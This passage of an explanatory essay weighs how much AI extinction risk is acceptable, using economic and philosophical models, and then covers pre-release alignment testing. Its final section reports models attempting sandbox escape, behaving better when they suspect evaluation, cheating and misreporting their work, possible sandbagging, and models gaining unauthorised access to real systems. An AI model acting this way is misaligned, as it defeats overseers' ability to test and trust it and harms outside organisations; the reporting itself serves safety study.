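Jones first assumes a risk of 1 percent, values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption, and supposes that spending 1 percent more would cut the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The best amount to spend is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of income. More optimistic assumptions about what the money could achieve raise this to 15.8 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent. The figure for effectiveness is the least well supported, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of research removes. If the risk is low and the research achieves little, the best amount to spend can be zero.

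### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that an expected loss can grow without limit even if no single outcome is infinitely bad. This result, from his work on climate change, became known as the dismal theorem.

The argument begins with the idea that an extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that an extra pound becomes 100 times as valuable to people if their consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as valuable if it falls to a hundredth. On this assumption, the extra pound's value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

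In a *thin-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve for people's heights, the probability of an outcome falls very quickly as outcomes become more extreme. In a *fat-tailed* one, such as the sizes of earthquakes, it falls slowly. Weitzman argued that people who estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data should expect a fat tail, because even if the true distribution is a bell curve, it could be much wider than their data suggest.

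Finally, people multiply each value by its probability and add up the products. The probabilities below are invented to show the contrast.

| Future consumption, compared with today's | Value of an extra pound | Thin-tailed probability | Product | Fat-tailed probability | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One tenth | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
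| One thousandth | 1 million | 1 in a billion billion | a trillionth | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The later rows add almost nothing to the total with the thin tail, but with the fat tail each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. A pound certain to reach the future would then have an infinite expected value, so people today should give up almost everything they have to send one pound to the future.

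Weitzman did not recommend this. He thought that people have to set a limit somewhere, perhaps by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, and that the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition has absurd consequences, since a society that met it would pay almost any price to remove even the smallest chance of losing everything to an asteroid. Nordhaus added that people can learn how fast the climate is changing and respond before the worst happens. That argument works well for a slow danger but is weaker for one that gives no warning.

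If utility has a lowest possible value, the expected loss can't be infinite, because it can't exceed the largest possible loss. Such a floor seems the right repair, but the result can depend on where it is set. Setting it ten times lower may make the worst outcomes matter ten times as much, and data about ordinary losses don't show where the floor is. Economists also use utility functions that have a ceiling but no floor. A ceiling limits what people can gain from enormous wealth, which is important in Jones's work on AI, but it doesn't prevent the infinite expected loss in the dismal theorem.

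### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Even a finite loss can determine which option has the higher expected value if it is large enough. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines *fanaticism* as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse, and for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugger, an unarmed stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe the stranger, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the promised reward is large enough, unless your utility has an upper limit.

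It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Suppose a dying person can have one more year of good life for certain, or a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. The gamble seems clearly better. The person is then offered further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks as good as the first, but after accepting 10,000 of them, the person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die today.

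*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, considers a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of winning a prize but makes the prize much larger. It proves that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory favours making all the trades. A *timid* theory favours stopping at some point, even though the next trade would lower the chance only slightly, no matter how large the prize. A *non-transitive* theory allows every trade to be an improvement while the last position is worse than the first, so a person following it could keep trading and end up back where they started.

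Putting a ceiling on utility means accepting timidity. That may be the least bad choice, but Russell examines a strange consequence of it. If the total value of the world has a ceiling, how much another happy life adds depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. Whether to take a risk today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt or live happily in a distant galaxy.

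Everyday examples don't settle the matter, because excessive timidity and recklessness are both familiar mistakes. Francis points out in *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, that it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a violent loan shark on the strength of a lottery ticket.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend ordinary expected value with a "many muggers" reply. If one stranger might give you a fortune for your wallet, some other unlikely person might give you a fortune for keeping it, and you have no more reason to expect the first than the second. Much the same reply answers the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. It works when the possibilities are symmetrical, but it helps less with a model that might escape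 its developer's control, because researchers can explain how that would happen and nobody has an equally good explanation of how withholding the model would cause the same disaster.

Fanaticism is also a poor description of most worries about AI. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. People routinely act on chances of that size when they buy insurance. The paradox matters more for someone who puts the risk of one release at one in a million, which still gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Häggström would take that figure very seriously but would not treat it as decisive by itself, because philosophers have not agreed on how to combine such small probabilities with such large losses.

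### Adding the people who might live later

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth. If their lives count as much as those of people alive now, the expected loss from a one in a million chance of extinction is 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Because this loss is more than a million times larger, the break-even probability is more than a million times lower if a release benefits only people alive now.

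But future people could also benefit from a release. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of destroying itself by some means other than AI, and that safe, powerful AI would cut this to 10 percent. Without AI, the chance of a long future is 80 percent. With AI, it is 90 percent multiplied by the chance that the AI itself causes no catastrophe. These chances are equal when the risk from AI is about 11 percent, so a planner who cared only about the long future would accept any lower risk.

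But the same planner would be extremely patient. If humanity could last a million years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100,000 of its future. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be justified if they make survival more likely.

One objection to counting future people is that someone who is never born isn't deprived of anything. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and extinction is bad because of what it does to people who are alive. Many people find this view natural when deciding whether to have a child, but it is harder to accept when judging a policy that would leave no one alive in 200 years, even if everyone alive today were content with that policy.

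Others would count future people but give their welfare less weight the later they live, as governments do with future costs and benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one life today counts as much as about 2.6 million lives 500 years from now. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner who discounts the future may prefer rapid growth from AI even if it makes eventual extinction certain. This is a strong reason to doubt that people's welfare should be discounted merely because it comes later, though it is reasonable to discount for the chance that they will never exist.

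Some people who want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes object, on political grounds, to basing the case on future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that counting the whole future would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments can't demand. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending than governments now do. Häggström has come to think the argument from future generations is impractical and unnecessary, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. Both objections concern how to persuade people, so neither shows that future lives don't matter.

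### When the probability is a range

If the evidence fixes a probability only within a range, each option has a range of expected values. The second step of Stewart's procedure judges each option by the lowest expected value in its range. This step can also be used as a rule on its own, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out formally in 1989. Unlike maximin, the rule takes account of probabilities. If everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was below one in a billion, maximin would still forbid the action, but this rule might well allow it.

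For a choice between acting and not acting, following the rule means comparing the highest credible probability with the break-even probability. In the earlier example, where the probability ranged from 0.1 to 20 percent, the expected value of acting ranged from 9.89 to −12. Someone who followed the rule and could not test first would therefore not act.

That may be too cautious, because the rule gives the same answer whether the range is 0.1 to 20 percent or 19 to 20. A more flexible rule, usually credited to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight *w* to the lowest expected value and the rest to the highest:

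*w* × (−12) + (1 − *w*) × 9.89

The total is positive if *w* is less than about 0.45, so someone who gives the worst probability 40 percent of the weight would act, and someone who gives it 50 percent would not. Evidence about the danger can't show which of them is right, because the weight describes an attitude to uncertainty.

Both rules depend on who chooses the ends of the range. If one expert raises the upper end from 20 to 60 percent, the decision may change even if everyone else thinks that expert is wrong. Not acting can also have an unknown risk, such as the risk from a competitor's more dangerous model. A fair comparison would use the worst credible figure for that risk as well.

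### Jones: how much extinction risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) also asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six, or about 6 percent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 percent, so the planner keeps the AI running. As people grow richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and the planner switches the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

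How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, with no ceiling. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but has a 33 percent chance of killing them all. Jones also considers a utility function of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. People today have a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. In this case the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 percent.

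The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the loss from the first year of AI is 12 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10 percent, so the planner never switches AI on under either kind of utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. The planner compares using AI with never using it, and the table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

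| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (the ceiling of 7) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Each of these break-even probabilities is the benefit of AI divided by everything people would lose if it killed them. When utility has a ceiling, even infinite wealth adds little to the benefit, but longer lives add a great deal because extra years of life have the same kind of value as the years extinction would take away. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so the discounted length of a life rises from 50 years to about 67. That increase would justify a risk of about 25 percent, even without economic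 growth.

A planner who cares more about the future is more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With the ceiling of 7 and infinite consumption, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

The 91 percent figure assumes the planner must use the AI now or never. If people could wait and get the same cures from a safer system, hardly any planner who cared about the far future would take such a gamble. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and says his calculations apply once it can't be. He also warns that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse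 and would accept less risk than the table gives.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the first model, which assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Allowing 2 percent growth without AI cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 in one case. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that reduces the AI's risk by 5 or 10 percent. The pause raises welfare only if extra wealth keeps much of its value and either the planner discounts the future very little or the risk falls by 10 percent. In the other cases, the lost growth outweighs the added safety.

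### Bostrom: the deaths that delay would allow

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves out future generations and focuses on how long people alive today can expect to live. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

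In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch would keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The benefit is 1,360 years and the loss in a disaster is 1,400, so the break-even probability of disaster is 97 percent. This high figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the benefit would be 20 years, the loss 60, and the break-even probability 33 percent.

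The 97 percent figure assumes that the choice is now or never, so Bostrom next considers what happens if people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After one year the risk is 27 percent, but about 2.5 percent of people have died. The chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch is 97.5 percent of 73 percent, or about 71 percent, which is slightly better than the 70 percent chance from launching at once. If the risk has already fallen to 20 percent, another year lowers it to 18 percent, but the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch stays at about 80 percent. People who want to live as long as possible would therefore launch once the risk had fallen to roughly 20 percent.

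The best delay is very sensitive to other assumptions. The following results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* all start from a 50 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Assumptions | Research removes 1% of the risk each year | Research removes 10% each year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years |
| Discount later years by 3% a year | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years |
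| Also make life after the launch twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |
| Also give less weight to extra years in a long life | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years |

If safety research is slow, changing the assumption about how people value later years moves the best launch date by almost three decades. The dates differ much less if research is faster. How much the philosophical choices matter therefore depends on the speed of safety research, which nobody can predict well.

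Bostrom's preferred strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a further assumption about the speed of safety research. He supposes that this research is moderately productive until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, and then becomes much faster for a few months because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, research removes 5 percent of the risk a year for five years, then 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next year. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause after the system is ready lasts about nine months. Across eight such scenarios, the best pause ranges from none to 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20 percent, and from about four months to four years if it is 50 percent.

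Hurrying to build a system and then pausing for safety research is much less attractive if the pause brings no burst of progress. A system that can deceive its testers might make research harder during the pause, in which case hurrying to build it would gain little safety. The best pause would be longer if ordinary medicine greatly reduced deaths first. In one scenario with a 50 percent initial risk, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with less discounting.

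When Bostrom treats the risk as unknown, he gives equal probability to seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. The chemical plant example also treated ignorance as equal chances, which made the plant's risk depend on how people divided up the possibilities. Bostrom's more useful result is that, when the risk is unknown, launching sooner if tests go well and later if they go badly is better than fixing a launch date, provided that the tests are informative and the developer would act on a bad result.

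Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy on this basis. Real pauses could go wrong in ways the models leave out, for example by moving research into secret military projects or by becoming permanent. A commenter on the paper objected that, by its reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. This is overstated, since even in the simplest model a gamble with less than about a 3 percent chance of success is not worth taking, but the commenter is right that the paper's conclusions depend mostly on leaving out future generations. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

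In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this defence inadequate because policymakers may use the conclusions and forget the restriction. He also thinks the models misrepresent what living people want, since many care about humanity's future as well as their own lifespans. He guesses that most would not accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom himself expects few people to take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never asks whether the people whose lives are at stake would have to consent.

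## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse surgery, and nobody can opt out of a risk that a developer imposes on the whole world. Häggström points out that even the taxi driver in the drawbridge example asks the passengers first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger.

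### Why everyone can't have a veto

In medicine, *informed consent* means that a doctor explains the risks of a treatment and the patient is free to refuse it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent doesn't work for large engineering projects. If everyone near a planned dam had to consent, any one of them could stop it. Letting a vote overrule objectors would remove their right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call the result informed consent.

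Giving everyone affected a veto would stop nearly everything, even if almost nobody used it. If each person had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing, a project that affects 50,000 people would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting everyone's agreement. A veto could also block delay, because a patient waiting for a cure might refuse the risk of going without it.

Hansson also argues that engineers often can't identify everyone a project will affect, and that consent comes too late. People can only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they might have preferred an alternative that nobody offered. For example, someone who rejects a general-purpose model might welcome a system that only designs medicines. Hansson accepts that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual employees and customers. An AI developer could therefore ask its testers for consent,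 but it could not ask everyone else in the world.

### What could take the place of consent

One substitute for consent is a fair exchange of risks and benefits. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. Other people may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic roughly fits this description because drivers endanger one another but all get to use the roads.

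Hansson's test is stricter than comparing total costs with total benefits. A factory that earns its owner £10 million and imposes a risk valued at £1 million on a nearby village passes a cost-benefit test, but it fails Hansson's test if the villagers get nothing. The owner might fix this by paying them or sharing the profits.

Accepting the risks of AI in return for its benefits would be a much better trade for some people than for others. A 1 percent risk of death might be worth taking for a cure if someone has a year to live, but not for their healthy grandchild. Developers could make the trade fairer by sharing their profits widely, but they would have to do so in advance because no one would be left to compensate after extinction.

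Voters could also authorise the risk. Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent even if their models turn out to be safe, because the companies plan to transform work and most of the rest of society. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, but he finds that neither condition holds. He cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race to superintelligence, but people who answer a poll are not authorising a policy.

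Even a well-informed American vote would leave out most of the people at risk, because Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. A majority can also vote to impose a risk on a minority that gains nothing from it, which Hansson's test forbids.

Regulators can study evidence that most voters have no time to read, and they don't profit from the product. When HSE calls a risk tolerable, it is trying to express society's judgment, under authority from Parliament. A legislature could combine the three substitutes for consent by deciding how to share the benefits, setting a limit on risk, and leaving a regulator to apply the limit to each model. But no legislature or regulator answers to everyone a frontier model might kill, so the combination would still be only a partial substitute.

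### Using the same limit for every release

Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole, his "Faust parameter". That doesn't entitle anyone to impose the same risk on a neighbour whose own limit is one in a million.

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases is:

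(1 − 0.02)³⁵ ≈ 0.49

The sum changes if the releases share a cause of failure. Suppose all developers use a training method that may have a hidden flaw. In every case in the table, the first release has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, but the cases differ in how the risks of later releases are related to that first risk.

| Source of the risk | Chance of surviving 35 releases |
|---|---:|
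| Each release has a separate 2% risk | 49% |
| There is a 10% chance of a shared flaw, which gives each release a 20% risk | 90% |
| There is a 2% chance of a shared flaw, which makes any release fatal | 98% |

A shared cause lowers the total risk because the disasters would mostly occur in the same scenarios, and humanity can go extinct only once. People also learn more from each safe release. In the middle row, ten safe releases would lower the risk of the eleventh from 2 percent to about 0.24 percent.

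That is reassuring only if the early models could have revealed the flaw. If a model has to be very capable before the flaw can kill anyone, ten safe releases of weaker models are hardly evidence of safety. The risk might arrive all at once with the first model that is capable enough.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to the dice-rolling comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers and governments can make the probability of disaster very small through their choices. This is a fair criticism of treating the 2 percent risk as fixed, but the total risk depends on how fast the risk per release falls. If each release carried 10 percent less risk than the one before, the chance of surviving 35 independent releases would rise from 49 to 82 percent. The remaining 18 percent risk would still be nine times Aaronson's limit.

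### If a rival will release anyway

A developer may accept that the total risk is too high and still argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because a competitor would release a similar model. Häggström lists this, along with commercial incentives, among the likely reasons why companies continue, but says that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it. He compares their behaviour to always defecting in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better for itself by refusing to cooperate, though both would be better off if both cooperated.

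The argument relies on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. To calculate it, the developer has to choose a baseline, an assumption about what would happen without the release. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent if nobody releases a certain kind of model, 10 percent if one company does, and 11 percent if two do.

| What the rival will do | Risk if the developer holds back | Risk if it releases | Marginal risk |
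|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release whatever happens | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| Hold back whatever happens | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| Release only if the developer does | 1% | 11% | 10 points |

The same release adds either 1 or 10 points of risk, depending on the baseline. If each company assumes the other will release regardless, each can truthfully say that its own model adds only 1 point, even though together they have raised the risk by 10.

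The total can also creep up over time if each developer compares its new model only with those already on sale.

For its own decision, a developer should use the baseline it expects, but it needs to be very sure of its forecast. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the rival will release whatever happens, and otherwise it will hold back, the expected marginal risk is 5 points. If the rival releases a year later, researchers also have a year to find the danger. A government that can bind both companies has no reason to treat either release as inevitable, so it should compare 11 percent with 1 percent.

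Developers' best reply is that a careful company can make its marginal risk negative. Amodei argues that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. Other companies can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, if a careful developer's influence lowered the risk with two companies from 11 to 8 percent, its release would leave everyone facing a risk of 8 percent, instead of the 10 percent they would face if its rival released alone.

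If that were true, it would also largely answer the problem of consent, since few people would object to a reduction in their own risk. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it induces others to race too. The 10 percent baseline may then be too high, because the rival might have been slower or more careful without the competition. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence on its competitors' safety practices but also accelerates the field.

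The industry's history gives some support to Mowshowitz. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group could see the existing companies as a danger it had to counter, and each added another competitor. This doesn't show that Anthropic has increased the risk, because its influence on safety practices might outweigh its effect on speed. Nobody can check by observing a world without Anthropic, and the company making the claim profits from the release.

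### One mistaken optimist is enough

Too many releases can happen even if every developer cares only about the common good. Suppose five developers can each release a model that would in fact do more harm than good. They assess it separately, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is most likely to have overestimated the benefits. If the five developers shared their assessments and released the model only when at least three thought it was safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 6 percent. Sharing helps less if they all rely on the same faulty test, because their mistakes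 are not independent.

A universal veto has the opposite problem. If the model were beneficial and each of the five had a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 67 percent chance that someone blocked it. Majority decisions reduce both kinds of mistake. But when the harm would be irreversible, the group might reasonably require four of the five votes to approve a model, since it can approve one later but can't undo a catastrophe.

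### Slowing down together

Many people inside AI companies think no company can solve this problem alone. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

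Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July. It later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, without committing their employers to do so now. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

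In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Later that month, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal limit on the speed of AI development. Under the proposal, described in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei wants these rules in law because he sees no other way to make every company comply.

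Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). These actions show that a company can slow down a little by itself. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much longer it might wait if its competitors had to do the same.

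David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, opposes a legal requirement. In September he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and argued for relying on product liability rather than a system of government approvals to discipline AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough by itself. They seem right about the largest catastrophes, because the threat of damages does too little to deter them.

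Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large companies could absorb the plan's fixed costs, while businesses that make many small custom models could not. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would avoid much of this problem. But it would not address the dangers of smaller models that anyone can download and modify. VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates have long pointed out these dangers.

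The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps the others behind. That is a good reason to let someone else design the rule, though a rule that benefits Anthropic can still make people safer.

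The proposed wait may also be too short to matter much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the danger. These figures come from one forecast of a very uncertain process, and a wait would slow progress more if each new AI model were a much better researcher than the last. Even a short wait could prevent a disaster if testers found a serious problem in that time and the government used its power to block the model.

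An American law would not bind developers in other countries, so American companies could still argue that a foreign rival will go ahead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes coordinating with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it. Häggström thinks people who invoke China tend to forget that its leaders are probably no more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. If he is right, both governments have a reason to accept a common limit, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

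## What is known about a model's alignment before release

A waiting period before release helps only if testers can use the time to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic released its newest models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

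With each major release, Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a long document that describes its tests of the model and its conclusions. The evidence about alignment comes from tests of behaviour, inspection of the model's reasoning and internal states, use by the company's staff, and outside evaluation.

### Tests of behaviour

Testers can look for misalignment by giving a model an opportunity to misbehave. For example, they can put it in a *sandbox* (a closed-off computer environment) that they have deliberately weakened, and see whether it tries to get out. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 tried in about 3.1 percent of such scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1.

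An escape attempt shows that a model will break a rule in at least some circumstances. A fall in attempts is harder to interpret, because the newer model may be better behaved or just better at spotting tests. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that both models voice suspicion of being evaluated more often than any of its recent models, and that this makes it harder to assess how they will act in real use.

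A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 percent to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

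Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of the situations it takes to be real and 5 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 40 percent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

of their scenarios. If a later version recognises 95 percent of tests, they will see it in about 6 percent, even if the model behaves no better in real use.

Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is, because a model may be more reckless if it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that attacks what it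 believes to be a practice target may not knowingly attack a real one, which is a reason not to treat these incidents as proof of hostile aims. The incidents still affected real organisations, regardless of what the models believed.

### Reasoning and internal states

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning may reveal an intention that does not show in the answer. This check works only if the model does not tailor its reasoning to its readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

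Mythos 5.2 did even better on several tests of covert ability, particularly when the monitor could not see its reasoning. Its absolute scores on the newest tests were low, and Anthropic concludes that it can still rely on detecting harmful actions when the stakes are high. But a low score is reassuring only if the model tried. A model skilled at deception could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and might have a reason to.

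A model's written explanation of its work can also mislead careful readers. When peralice's grading software flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model's account looked so honest that the software seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model's code used different numbers from the ones in its account.

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes as it works instead of relying on what it writes. They have tools that translate some of these numbers into recognisable concepts, such as the thought that a situation is a test. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with such tools reviewed the transcripts of Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal suspicion of being tested was connected to a particular choice the model made. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*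 (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that score, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

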